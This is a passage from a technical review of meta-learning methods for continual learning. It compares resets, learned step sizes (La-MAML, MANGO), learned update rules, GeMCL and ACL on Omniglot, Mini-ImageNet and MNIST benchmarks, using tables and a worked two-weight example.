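The gates made no measurable difference in one test and hurt performance in another, where every weight could change at meta-testing. In the second test, ANML, which uses gates, scored 25.3%, while the meta-learned network without them scored 40.3%.

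Without resets, the outer loop made no difference on the 600-character test either. Adding only resets to ordinary pretraining raised the score by 14 points, just over half of the 26-point gap between the plain network and the best one. With resets, meta-learning scored nearly 11 points higher than alternating training.

The first row also suggests that meta-learning is less necessary than the 2020 comparison made it seem. In that comparison, an ordinarily pretrained network with OML's architecture lost 99% of its accuracy when the characters came in order. With ANML's smaller prediction network and only the last layer learning, ordinary pretraining reaches 42.0%, close to the 44.2% of one-layer OML.

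### Why resets help

Javed and White had used the same reset in OML, but according to Frati and colleagues, they considered it non-essential and saw it mainly as a way to keep the outer loop's gradients large. A likely reason the reset matters is that without it, the network may already recognise a character. Its error is then small, so the 20 updates barely change the weights and do little damage for the outer loop to reduce.

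In the two-weight network, for instance, a start at (0, 2) leaves nothing to learn on B, so measuring A afterwards doesn't show whether learning B would harm A. Resets ensure that real learning happens in the inner loop, so on this account they are part of what makes the outer objective measure retention. That would explain why the outer loop adds nothing without resets.

But resets also help ordinary pretraining, which has no outer loop. Frati and colleagues suggest that after a reset, the gradients change the earlier layers' features to suit a last layer with new random weights, so that after many resets, a new last layer can learn quickly from those features. More resetting generally helped more. When the researchers later fine-tuned the whole network on shuffled images of new characters, accuracy rose from 69.0% with no resets to 71.3% with a few classes reset at a time and 78.3% with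 all classes reset at once.

In the shuffled tests with resets, ordinary pretraining reached 78.4%, alternating training 78.5% and meta-learning 77.8%. The resets improved all three by about 9 points, even though there was no sequence of classes to forget. The outer loop added nothing in these tests, but it added nearly 11 points on ordered data. So on Omniglot, resets mostly make new classes easier to learn, while working backwards through the updates in the outer loop helps specifically when classes arrive one after another. These results are good evidence for training on retention directly, even though they remove the case for gating.

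### What Omniglot can test

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters, with 20 images of each. Few other collections have enough classes to test a model on 600 new ones, so Omniglot is useful for measuring retention over long sequences. But its images are simple, and *Prior-Knowledge and Attention-based Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Learning* (2018) notes that meta-learners could already easily exceed 95% accuracy on most Omniglot tests, which typically involve 5 or 20 characters at a time.

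The low scores on the 600-character test therefore come from the number of classes, the order of the data and the small number of images, not from complicated pictures. The small number of images limits the scores even without forgetting, since ANML reached only 75.4% after 20 passes over shuffled data.

The meta-training and test characters come from the same collection, so the outer loop can also specialise in simple handwritten symbols, as OML's poor results on MNIST suggest. Beaulieu and colleagues noted that ANML had yet to be tested on more complex tasks and unfamiliar kinds of data.

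Frati and colleagues repeated their experiment on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The networks learned 20 new classes from 30 images per class, so random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Preparation | Without resets (%) | With resets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Alternating training | 22.0 | 30.2 |
| Meta-learning, no gates | 21.0 | 23.3 |

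On photographs, practising on one class at a time mattered most, and resets helped substantially only when combined with it. The more compute-intensive outer loop did not help. Its result with resets may be partly due to unsuccessful meta-training, because the network recognised only 17.1% of images from its own pretraining classes, with large differences between runs. But when all the weights could learn at meta-testing, a better-trained version scored 21.2%, compared with 22.6% for alternating training, so meta-learning's lead on Omniglot did not carry over to photographs in that setting either.

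Alternating training keeps the main idea of the outer objective. After each class, it updates the weights to reduce the loss on new and old classes together. It omits only the calculation of how earlier updates contributed to that loss. The Mini-ImageNet results therefore suggest that this calculation isn't worth the extra compute, but they aren't evidence against practising sequential learning before the test.

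The team also tested resets on a larger network and on Omni-image, which has 1,000 classes of photographs with 20 similar images in each. Resets during ordinary pretraining raised accuracy from 22.7% to 33.1% on Omni-image, but only from 46.2% to 47.5% on Mini-ImageNet. Both tests used shuffled data, so they show that resets can help larger networks learn new classes but provide no evidence about retention. Frati's dissertation, *Zap it, Tune it, Learn it* (2025), concludes that repeated, controlled forgetting during training produces more adaptable features.

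### Later tests on photographs and sounds

*MetaCLBench* compares ANML with ordinary pretraining on two datasets of photographs and three of sounds. The table also includes a version of ANML that makes several passes over shuffled data, and LifeLearner, which combines ANML with replay of compressed examples. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | New classes | Ordinary pretraining | ANML | LifeLearner | ANML, shuffled data |
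|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 20 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Spoken commands | 10 | 21.3 | 42.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| City sounds | 5 | 18.2 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Environmental sounds | 20 | 19.6 | 30.8 | 38.1 | 43.5 |

ANML barely beat ordinary pretraining on CIFAR-100 and beat it by 7 points on Mini-ImageNet. Its gains on sounds were larger, although the 41-point gain on city sounds is partly due to a baseline that did slightly worse than guessing. In preliminary tests, ANML and OML differed very little with the same architecture, which fits the finding that gates contribute little.

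Replay helped much more on photographs. On both collections, LifeLearner scored within a point of ANML trained on shuffled data, so ANML alone had left much of the problem unsolved.

*Few-Shot and Continual Learning with Attentive Independent Mechanisms* (Lee, Huang and Lee, 2021) uses a more elaborate form of gating. It adds a set of small expert modules after the feature extractor, and for each input the network activates and updates only the few that match it best. During training, the network chooses at random from a slightly larger group of good matches, so that the same few modules aren't used for every task.

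In *MetaCLBench*, the benefits vary widely by dataset. Adding these modules to ANML raised accuracy from 27.2% to 34.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.9% to 71.0% on spoken commands, but lowered it from 59.6% to 43.9% on city sounds. On CIFAR-100, they also increased peak memory from about 40 to 1,093 megabytes.

In *Continual learning under domain transfer with sparse synaptic bursting*, Beaulieu, Clune and Cheney (2021) instead use a second network to regulate individual weights. Meta-training begins with all of these weights suppressed and gradually releases some of them. The trained system learned classes in sequence from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two datasets it had not seen before, with little forgetting. Testing on new datasets addresses a weakness of Omniglot, where the training and test classes come from the same source. But low forgetting on new data doesn't by itself show that the gates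 are responsible, since ANML's results on new characters had also looked like evidence for gating.

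## Learned step sizes, penalty strengths and update rules

OML and ANML train features for retention, then use plain gradient descent in the inner loop. An outer loop can also change the update itself. These changes range from learning a step size for each weight to replacing gradient descent with a trained network.

### A step size for every weight

Gradient descent normally uses one step size for the whole network. La-MAML, short for "look-ahead" meta-learning, gives each weight its own step size and keeps adjusting it as data arrives. Gupta, Yadav and Paull (2020), in *La-MAML*, combine this with a small store of old examples. The method repeats five steps:

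1. Take a small batch of new examples and add a random sample from the store.
2. Starting from the current weights θ₀, take one trial step per new example, using each weight's own step size αᵢ. This leads to weights θ_k.
3. Measure the loss L of the network with weights θ_k on the combined batch.
4. Adjust the step sizes to lower L.
5. Discard the trial steps, return to θ₀ and take one real step with the new step sizes.

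The two updates are

new αᵢ = αᵢ − η × ∂L/∂αᵢ

new θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ − max(0, new αᵢ) × ∂L/∂θ₀,ᵢ,

where η controls how fast the step sizes change. To a first approximation,

∂L/∂αᵢ ≈ −(gradient of L at θ_k for weight i) × (sum of the trial gradients for weight i).

If the two factors on the right have the same sign, the trial steps moved the weight in a direction that lowers the combined loss, so its step size rises. If their signs differ, the step size falls, and a weight whose step size reaches zero stops moving. The step size can recover later, whereas EWC's penalties accumulate.

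Suppose the two-weight network has learned A and is at (1, 1), with A's example in the store and both step sizes at 0.1. A trial step on B, where the gradient is (1, 0), moves the weights to (0.9, 1). The error there is −0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, so the gradient of the combined loss is (0.8, −0.1). The product of the two gradients for w₁ is 0.8, which is positive, so its step size rises. If the weights start at (0.3, 1) instead, where A's error is larger in magnitude than B's, the product is about −0.14 and the step size falls.

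The real step also raises w₂ slightly, because the combined gradient includes A's example. Ordinary replay doesn't raise w₂ on its first step, because the error on A is still zero at (1, 1). La-MAML measures the loss after a trial step, so it gets a corrective gradient before the real weights change.

Step sizes couldn't achieve this without the stored example. If the network at (1, 1) trains only on B, the gradient for w₂ is always zero, so no step size can move w₂. The step size for w₁ only determines how fast w₁ falls, and A's answer falls with it. An outer loop that set the step sizes before training on A could freeze w₁ and train only w₂ on A, moving the weights from (0, 0) to (0, 2). This works only because B's target happens to be 0.

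A rule that solves both tasks from (1, 1) has to combine information across weights. For example,

change in (w₁, w₂) = −α × g₁ × (1, −1),

where g₁ is B's gradient for w₁. This raises w₂ by as much as it lowers w₁, so the weights move in the direction (−1, +1) from (1, 1) to (0, 2), and A's answer stays at 2 throughout. It also works for any other target for B.

### What learned step sizes add

Gupta and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, split into 40 tasks. Each task had five classes, and the model was given the task's identity during testing. The methods could store 200 examples for CIFAR-100 and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows results after a single pass through the data, with accuracy in per cent and backward transfer in points.

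| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 backward transfer | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 47.9 | −12.5 | 39.4 | −14.3 |
| Meta-Experience Replay | 51.4 | −12.8 | 44.9 | −12.5 |
| La-MAML with one fixed step size | 55.6 | −9.5 | 48.8 | −7.6 |
| La-MAML | 61.2 | −9.0 | 52.6 | −3.7 |

The third row isolates the effect of learning the step sizes, which added 5.6 points to final accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. The formula that links final accuracy to backward transfer also gives the average accuracy right after each task was learned. On CIFAR-100, this rose from about 65% to 70% while forgetting barely changed, so the gain came mostly from learning each task better in the first place. On Tiny-ImageNet, it stayed at about 56%, so the whole gain came from better retention.

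On rotated and shuffled digits, learned step sizes made almost no difference to accuracy, and La-MAML roughly matched Meta-Experience Replay in about a fifth of the training time. With up to ten passes over CIFAR-100, La-MAML reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for replay and 85.6% for joint training.

### Learning how hard a penalty should pull

EWC fixes the strength of its penalty before training. Awasthi, Apolinario and Roy (2026), in *MANGO*, keep a quadratic penalty but learn its strength during training. They don't estimate each weight's importance, and instead use one strength for each main block of layers, which gives only five or six learned numbers for the whole network. The training loss is

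loss on the data + Σ (λ_b/2) × (squared distance of block b's weights from their values after the previous task),

where λ_b is the strength for block b and the sum runs over the blocks. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of this loss.
2. Multiply each weight's gradient by a gate between 0 and 1.
3. Take a trial step with the gated gradient.
4. Measure the loss on stored examples at the trial weights, and change each λ_b to reduce that loss.
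5. Apply the gated step to the real weights. The new strengths take effect in later batches.

In the experiments, the strengths changed only every three or five batches. The stored examples serve both to train the network and to measure forgetting.

The strengths affect the trial weights only through the pull towards the old weights. For one block, the derivative of the replay loss with respect to λ is therefore

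−(step size) × Σ gateᵢ × (θᵢ − old θᵢ) × (gradient of the replay loss for weight i).

λ rises if the weights have drifted in a direction that raises the replay loss, and falls if the drift has helped the old tasks. In the two-weight network, ignoring the gates, a drift from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1) raises λ because it makes A's answer wrong. A drift to (0.5, 1.5) leaves λ unchanged because A's answer is still 2. The learned strength therefore responds to harm, but the penalty still pulls the weights straight back to (1, 1) in both cases. The outer loop adjusts the strength of the pull but not its direction within a block.

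The gate is designed by hand:

gate = sigmoid(weight / standard deviation of the weights in its layer),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Awasthi and colleagues intend the gate to protect sensitive weights. But as published, the formula uses the weight's sign as well as its size. A weight one standard deviation above zero gets a gate of 0.73, and one equally far below zero gets 0.27. Nothing in the formula measures how much an old task depends on the weight.

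### MANGO's results

Awasthi and colleagues tested MANGO in the class-incremental setting, with one pass through the data and 2,000 stored examples. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it reached 19.7% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for the best rival, a replay method called LODE. On Tiny-ImageNet split into ten tasks, it reached 25.2%, and LODE reached 10.0%. These are large relative gains, but accuracy is still low. La-MAML's higher scores aren't comparable, because in its tests the network was told which task each image came from.

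The 37.3% that the paper reports as a relative error reduction on CIFAR-100 is the relative gain in accuracy (19.72/14.36 = 1.373). The error rate fell from 85.6% to 80.3%, a relative reduction of about 6%. The other methods all ran at MANGO's step size, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

MANGO's lead over LODE on CIFAR-100 came from learning new classes much better, even though it forgot far more of them. Its backward transfer was −38.2 points, compared with −9.0 for LODE. These figures imply that MANGO averaged about 56% accuracy immediately after learning each task and LODE about 23%. On Tiny-ImageNet, MANGO retained more than LODE, with a backward transfer of −6.5 points compared with −16.7.

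On CLEAR-10, where the same ten classes change in appearance over time, MANGO had a backward transfer of +15.1 points, but its final accuracy of 66.9% was only 1.7 points above plain replay's. The figures imply that MANGO's accuracy immediately after training on each period averaged only about 53%, compared with 74% for replay. Much of the positive transfer therefore reflects low initial accuracy.

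Removing parts of the method shows how much the learned strengths contributed. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Replay with gates, no penalty | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Replay with gates, strengths not learned | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Full method | 19.7 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-100, learning the strengths added 0.9 points, less than the spread between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet it added 7 points, which is good evidence that learned strengths can matter. But on both datasets, most of MANGO's lead over plain replay came from the hand-designed gate.

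### A network that calculates the update

A more ambitious approach is to train a second network to calculate the weight changes. Vuorio, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Meta Continual Learning*, used a network with two layers of ten units that handles one weight at a time. Its inputs include the weight's gradient on the new task, its current value, its value after the previous task, and its average squared gradient on the previous task. The network's output, scaled by a constant, is the change to that weight.

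EWC with gradient descent uses the same four quantities in a fixed formula:

change = −α × [gradient + λ × importance × (current value − old value)],

where the importance is an average squared gradient. Vuorio and colleagues let an outer loop find the formula instead. After each update, the outer loop measures the main network's loss on the previous and current tasks together, and changes the small network to reduce it. To save computation, it works backwards through only the latest update.

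They meta-trained on versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels and used validation data to choose the best of ten trained rules. They then tested that rule on new shuffles and on a split of the ten digits into two tasks. The table compares the rule's average accuracies, in per cent, with published results for other methods. Incremental moment matching trains a network on each task and then merges the networks' weights.

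| Method | Digits 0–4, then 5–9 | Three pixel shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, untuned | 47.7 | 89.2 |
| Gradient descent, tuned | 71.3 | 95.5 |
| EWC | 52.7 | 98.2 |
| Learned update rule | 82.3 | 95.5 |
| Incremental moment matching | 94.1 | 98.3 |

The learned rule beat EWC by 30 points on the split digits, where the network had to choose among all ten classes, but was well behind incremental moment matching. On the shuffled digits, it did no better than tuned gradient descent. The experiment showed that an outer loop can find a rule that reduces forgetting, but not that such a rule is better than a good hand-designed method. It covered at most three tasks, and the rule used information about only the most recent earlier task.

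Because the rule handles weights one at a time, it can't reliably balance changes between them. In the two-weight network, it could move w₂ even when w₂'s gradient is zero, but it would have no information about how far w₁ had moved. Hand-designed projection methods can balance the changes by removing the part of an update that lies along directions the old tasks use. Removing the part of B's gradient (1, 0) that lies along A's input (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (−1, +1). Awasthi and colleagues object that such methods need more and more memory as tasks accumulate.

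### An optimiser with attention

*Learning to Learn Without Forgetting Using Attention* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the small network with a transformer that processes many weights together. The transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different inputs, lets the change to one weight depend on the values of others. The transformer also receives a summary of the current task and a score for each weight based on the gradient of the current task's loss. It calculates changes for every layer except the last, which learns by gradient descent.

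This design learns more of the update rule but trains less directly for retention, because its outer loss covers only held-out examples from the current task. A hand-set cutoff provides most of the protection for old tasks. It keeps the top 60% of the scores and sets the rest to zero, which is meant to limit the transformer's changes to the other weights.

The test is also easier than usual in one respect, because the network gets five labelled examples per class and takes 50 adaptation steps before it is tested on any task, old or new. As in Inamdar and colleagues' experiments, the test therefore measures how well the network recovers old tasks after a few examples, rather than what it can do immediately.

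The most useful comparison is with ordinary meta-learning that updates the weights by gradient descent. Each entry gives average accuracy in per cent, then backward transfer in points.

| Data | Gradient descent | Learned optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 86.1, −14.3 | 92.8, −6.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 65.7, −19.5 | 62.1, −1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, five tasks | 46.2, −36.2 | 50.0, −15.0 |

The learned optimiser forgot less on all three. But on rotated digits, judging by the figures, its accuracy immediately after learning each task averaged only about 64%, compared with 83% for gradient descent, so it had less to forget and finished with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100 its initial accuracy was also lower, about 62% compared with 75%, but it retained enough to finish 4 points ahead.

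When Vettoruzzo and colleagues removed the hand-designed scores from the optimiser, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on Split MNIST and 6.8 on CIFAR-100. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes its inputs in sequence, lowered accuracy by 22 and 25 points respectively.

Their CIFAR-100 comparison also included La-MAML, which scored 52.6%, about the same as EWC's 52.5%, even though La-MAML stores old examples. Both methods were also given the task identity, which is an advantage. La-MAML's lead in its own experiments may therefore depend on the test and its settings.

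A learned optimiser of this kind needs more meta-training to work with a different network architecture. It also becomes computationally demanding as the number of weights grows. Vettoruzzo and colleagues suggest updating only the last layers of large networks.

### Running averages that cannot forget

The opposite approach is to learn the features and use a simple, fixed rule that doesn't forget. Banayeeanzade, Mirzaiezadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, did this with GeMCL, which describes each class by the average and spread of its features. A meta-trained network turns each image into a list of feature values, z. When the nth example of a class arrives, the method updates two running averages for each feature:

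new mean = ((n − 1) × old mean + z)/n

new mean square = ((n − 1) × old mean square + z²)/n.

The variance, which measures spread, is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Suppose one feature takes the values 4, 8 and 12 on three pictures of violins. The mean is 8 and the variance is about 10.7, whatever order the pictures arrive in. By contrast, a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in turn ends at 8.5 if the values increase and at 5.5 if they decrease, because later examples count for more.

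GeMCL assigns a new image to the class under which the image's features are most probable. Suppose pictures of pianos give the values 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a variance of about 0.67. A new picture with the value 4.5 is closer to the piano mean than to the violin mean, but 4.5 is a far more likely value for a violin because violins vary much more. With only one or two examples of a class, the estimated variance would be unreliable, so GeMCL combines it with a prior based on how much the meta-training classes varied.

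Because GeMCL keeps separate statistics for each class, it also avoids the problem that makes weight penalties fail in class-incremental learning. Accuracy on an earlier class, such as pianos, can still fall when a new class has similar features, but it would fall just as much if all the classes had arrived together. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define immunity to forgetting as getting the same final classifier whether the data arrives in order or shuffled.

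They compared GeMCL with two last layers that learn by gradient descent, using 600 new Omniglot characters with 15 training images each. Accuracies are in per cent.

| How the last layer learns | Pretrained features, in order | Pretrained features, shuffled | Meta-trained features, in order | Meta-trained features, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all classes' weights | 23.6 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 82.9 |
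| Gradient descent on the current class's weights only | 61.0 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 |
| GeMCL's class averages | 75.9 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

With ordinary pretrained features, switching from gradient descent to class averages raised accuracy on ordered data by 52 points. Meta-training the features added another 11 points, so the fixed rule contributed much more than the outer loop. The middle row shows that just leaving the other classes' weights unchanged prevents much of the forgetting.

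On Mini-ImageNet photographs, meta-training raised GeMCL's accuracy from 55.9% to 59.2%. Gradient descent on pretrained features reached 60.9% on shuffled data, so a classifier that is completely unaffected by data order isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Extending the Bayesian rule

Lee and colleagues showed that GeMCL is a special case of their Bayesian method, which keeps a running average weighted by precision. They base the method on a classical theorem that, under certain conditions, only the exponential family of probability distributions allows a fixed number of statistics to summarise any amount of data without losing information. This family includes the normal distribution GeMCL uses but not the posterior over a neural network's weights, so they conclude that a network with limited memory must eventually forget something.

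In the classification tests, each method learned ten new classes from ten images per class. When meta-training and testing used different Chinese characters, OML misclassified 1.5% of test images and the Bayesian method 0.2%. When the test characters came from Omniglot instead, OML's error rose to 44.5% and the Bayesian method's to 2.3%. This suggests that a fixed rule can carry over to new data much better than learning by gradient descent, at least between these two collections of handwriting.

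More examples per class could make OML worse, because each example added an update that could damage earlier learning. The Bayesian method improved slightly with more examples. It took 40 minutes to meta-train for classification, compared with 6.5 hours for OML.

For tasks other than classification, Lee and colleagues keep running statistics for a list of 512 numbers that describes everything learned so far. A frozen network uses this list as an extra input, for example to complete a picture from its top half. On that task, their method's loss on Chinese characters was 0.100, slightly lower than OML's 0.105.

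Even without forgetting, the Bayesian method misclassified 23.1% of celebrity faces. It also ignores the order of training, which can be a drawback in a course where later lessons build on earlier ones, because the order then contains useful information.

GeMCL also depends on a suitable meta-training collection, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues note isn't always available. *Scaling few-shot spoken word classification with generative meta-continual learning* (2026) uses GeMCL to add spoken words to a growing vocabulary from five recordings each.

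### Doing without a separate meta-training phase

La-MAML and MANGO avoid the need for a meta-training collection by running the outer loop on the data stream itself. Cetin, Carta and Celiktutan (2023), in *A Simple Recipe to Meta-Learn Forward and Backward Transfer*, propose a simpler version called SiM4C, which they add to existing replay methods. At each training step, it takes a single trial step on the new data from the current weights θ:

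θ′ = θ − η × gradient of the loss on the new data.

It then changes θ to reduce

loss on new data at θ + replay loss at θ + loss on further new data at θ′ + replay loss at θ′.

The first two terms are ordinary replay. The other two measure how well the network does on new and old data after the trial step. The "further new data" can be the same images with different random changes, such as crops, so the method needs no additional examples. With only one trial step, calculating the exact gradient of the last two terms takes little computation.

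In the two-weight network, SiM4C has the same advantage as La-MAML, because w₂ starts to rise on the first real step. It adjusts the weights themselves and doesn't learn step sizes or penalty strengths.

Cetin and colleagues added the method to three replay methods and kept the original settings. Accuracy improved in 35 of 36 comparisons. Plain replay with 200 stored examples gained the most, rising from 44.8% to 54.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain replay's accuracy rose only from 8.5% to 8.9%. Gains were also smaller for stronger replay methods. DER++, which stores the network's old outputs as well as examples, improved from 64.9% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10.

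SiM4C can also use a separate meta-training phase. With one, it reached over 71% accuracy on the 600-character Omniglot test, compared with 62% for ANML and 56% for an improved version of OML in the same experiments. It also trained about four times faster than ANML. ANML clearly meta-overfitted, as its accuracy on new characters began to fall after 20,000 meta-training steps while its accuracy on the meta-training characters kept improving. SiM4C's accuracy on new characters levelled off near its peak.

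Cetin and colleagues attribute this partly to the exact gradient. They found that the public code for OML and ANML used a first-order approximation, which ignores how the inner updates change the gradient. They also credit the larger share of unseen examples in SiM4C's outer loss, which rewards learning that carries over to new images of the same class.

Without meta-training, some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from looking ahead, because the added terms give the network another version of each new image and a larger total gradient at every step. Still, SiM4C improves results consistently without new settings, so it is a practical way to add a retention objective to replay when no meta-training collection is available.

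## Sequence models that learn how to learn continually

Vuorio and colleagues' learned update rule still takes gradients as input and outputs changes to another network's weights. A more general approach gives a network the training examples themselves and uses the outer loop to train how the network processes them.

A sequence model takes in items in order and predicts the next one, as a language model does with text. To turn continual learning into a problem of this kind, researchers list labelled examples of task A, then labelled examples of task B, and finally a test input from either task without its label. The next item to predict is the missing label. The learner is whatever the network does to its internal state along the way:

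new state = U(old state, input, label)

answer = P(final state, test input).

The same network computes both U and P. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights over many such lists until the answers are good. The inner loop does not use gradient descent on the loss for A or B. At meta-testing, the trained weights stay fixed, and learning a new task changes only the state. Researchers use the term in-context learning when a language model learns from examples in its prompt.

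Researchers assign the labels at random in each list, so the network can find the right answer only by learning from the examples. If pianos were class 1 in every list, the network could store that fact in its trained weights and answer without using the examples.

Son and colleagues point out that this approach puts few constraints on how the learning works and can use any advance in sequence modelling. Its main weakness is that sequence models struggle with long sequences, and the researchers think learning from millions of examples this way would require a breakthrough.

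### A matrix that rewrites itself

Irie and colleagues built their method, Automated Continual Learning (ACL), around a self-referential weight matrix, which changes itself with every input. They first released the work in 2023, and a journal version followed in 2025. For each input u, a layer with the current matrix W takes three steps:

1. It multiplies W by u. The result contains the layer's output, a key k, a query q and a number β.
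2. It multiplies W by φ(k) to get v_old, the matrix's current response to the key, and by φ(q) to get v_new, a target for that response. The function φ, called softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. It moves the response to the key towards the target:

new W = W + σ(β) × (v_new − v_old) ⊗ φ(k).

Here σ(β) is a step size between 0 and 1, and ⊗ is the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith number of the first list times the jth number of the second.

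The last step is the delta rule, a 1960 method that amounts to one step of gradient descent on a squared error. Here, the layer generates the rule's input, target and step size itself. W also produces the next keys, queries and step sizes, so every update changes how the layer will learn from later examples. The outer loop trains only each such layer's starting matrix.

An update also changes the response to any other key k′, by

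σ(β) × (v_new − v_old) × (φ(k) · φ(k′)).

Two updates therefore interfere to the extent that their keys overlap, which is the same condition that OML's features have to meet.

After task A, the two-weight network's weights are (1, 1). With a step size of 1, a delta-rule update using B's input (1, 0) as the key and B's label 0 as the target moves them to (0, 1), and the output for A's input falls to 1, as it does under gradient descent. A second update with the key (0, 1) and the target 2 would then move the weights to (0, 2), which solves both tasks. B's data alone does not provide this second key and target. A self-modifying layer could still produce them, because its state also depends on A's examples, but only if the outer loop has trained it to.

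The matrix stays the same size however many examples arrive, and ACL stores no old examples.

### A loss that asks about A twice

Let W_A be the state after the network has processed A's examples, and W_AB the state after it has processed A's and then B's. The outer loop minimises

−log p(correct answer on A | W_A) − log p(correct answer on B | W_AB) − log p(correct answer on A | W_AB).

The first two terms reward learning each task, and the third rewards retaining accuracy on A after learning B. In the accuracy matrix, they correspond to R(1, 1), R(2, 2) and R(2, 1). With more tasks, the loss has a term for each task learned so far at every task boundary, which gives six terms for three tasks and fifteen for five. Each term needs only one more prediction from a saved state, so the extra computation is modest for short sequences.

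In the main experiments, each task was to classify images into five classes, given 15 examples of each class, and both tasks used the same five outputs. One network was meta-trained on Omniglot characters and Mini-ImageNet photographs, and another on Mini-ImageNet and FC100, a collection of small photographs based on CIFAR-100. The order of the two tasks alternated from batch to batch.

### Removing the third term

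Irie and colleagues then trained the same networks without the third term. When tested on new Omniglot classes after learning a Mini-ImageNet task, the network scored 22.9% without the term and 98.2% with it, where guessing would score 20%. For FC100 followed by Mini-ImageNet, the scores were 21.3% and 46.2%. They call the failure in-context catastrophic forgetting.

They also measured the third term during meta-training in networks that weren't trained to reduce it, and found that forgetting appeared as the network became able to learn the second task. In some runs, the network learned to learn both kinds of task at about the same time, and the third term rose as the first two fell. In others, the network first became good at learning Omniglot tasks. For roughly 3,000 steps it made no progress on Mini-ImageNet, and its retention of Omniglot improved along with its learning. When it began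 to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks too, its loss on the earlier Omniglot task started to rise.

The comparison between ACL's two versions is the cleanest test so far of whether retention has to be in the outer objective. The versions have the same architecture, meta-training data and order of examples, and differ only in one term of the loss, which rewards retention. Javed and White's comparison of OML with an encoder meta-trained for fast learning also changed how the inner loop presented its examples. Lack of capacity can't explain why ACL forgets task A without the retention term, because a state of the same size holds both tasks when the term is present. Gradient descent on task B's loss can't explain it either, because the inner loop doesn't use it and the layer instead updates itself using keys and targets that it generates. The outer loop could have found an update rule that retained A,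 but without a reward for retention it found one that overwrote A. Irie and colleagues suggest that such rules are easier to find because they don't have to account for the effect of new learning on old.

Retaining the first task did not lower accuracy on the second. When the networks learned the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then five CIFAR-10 classes, neither of which appeared in meta-training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.4% without the third term and 50.8% with it.

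The result applies to learners that can overwrite their state. GeMCL keeps a separate average for each class, so it retains old classes whatever its outer objective is. Retention can therefore come from the objective or from a fixed rule that prevents overwriting, but a flexible learner with neither will probably forget.

### Split MNIST without stored examples

Irie and colleagues compared ACL with other methods on the five tasks of Split MNIST. None of the methods stores old examples. Accuracies are in per cent.

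| Method | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental | Meta-training before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2 | 19.5 | None |
| EWC | 58.9 | 19.8 | None |
| OML, step size tuned | 69.9 | 24.9 | Omniglot |
| OML, step size and number of steps tuned | 73.6 | 34.2 | Omniglot |
| GeMCL | 63.8 | 79.0 | Omniglot |
| ACL, two-task loss | 72.2 | – | Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet |
| ACL, then five-task loss | 84.5 | 84.3 | The same, then more on Omniglot |

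Joint training reaches about 98% in both settings, according to van de Ven and Tolias. The two-task version of ACL has only five outputs, too few for the class-incremental test with ten digits.

ACL far outperforms EWC in the class-incremental setting, but it had already been trained on sequences made from about a thousand handwritten characters. EWC's network had not been trained on any images before its first pair of digits. The comparison shows that such prior training can produce a learner that succeeds where importance penalties fail, but not how well EWC would do if its network had first been trained on the same characters.

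GeMCL and OML are fairer comparisons because they were also meta-trained on Omniglot. But only the last version of ACL had extra meta-training on sequences of five tasks, the same number as in the test. On a class-incremental test with two tasks, ACL scored 71.5% before this extra meta-training and 96.0% after, while GeMCL scored 91.2%.

Irie and colleagues also used held-out MNIST images to decide which saved version of the final network to test. In the domain-incremental setting, accuracy was about 84% when they chose with MNIST images, 81.6% with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 75.2% with CIFAR-10. All three results beat the best hand-designed method in this setting, Learning without Forgetting, which scored 71.0%. But the choice of images changed accuracy by up to about 9 points, and a difference of that size could account for ACL's 5-point lead over GeMCL in the class-incremental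 setting. When the test used new Omniglot characters instead of digits, GeMCL scored 97.4% and ACL 96.8%.

ACL has a clearer advantage over GeMCL in handling different kinds of problem. In domain-incremental learning, one output has to cover several unrelated digits, which a single class average describes badly. GeMCL scored 63.8% in this setting, about the same as plain gradient descent.

### Longer lists and unfamiliar images

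A learned update rule may work only on task sequences that resemble those in meta-training. Irie and colleagues tested this with sequences of up to four tasks, using data the networks had not seen. Each entry below gives the accuracy on the first task, MNIST 0–4, and then on the newest task. The network with the three-task loss was also meta-trained on a third dataset.

| Latest task learned | No third term | Two-task loss | Three-task loss |
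|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0–4 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7, 49.4 | 81.5, 50.8 | 88.0, 52.9 |
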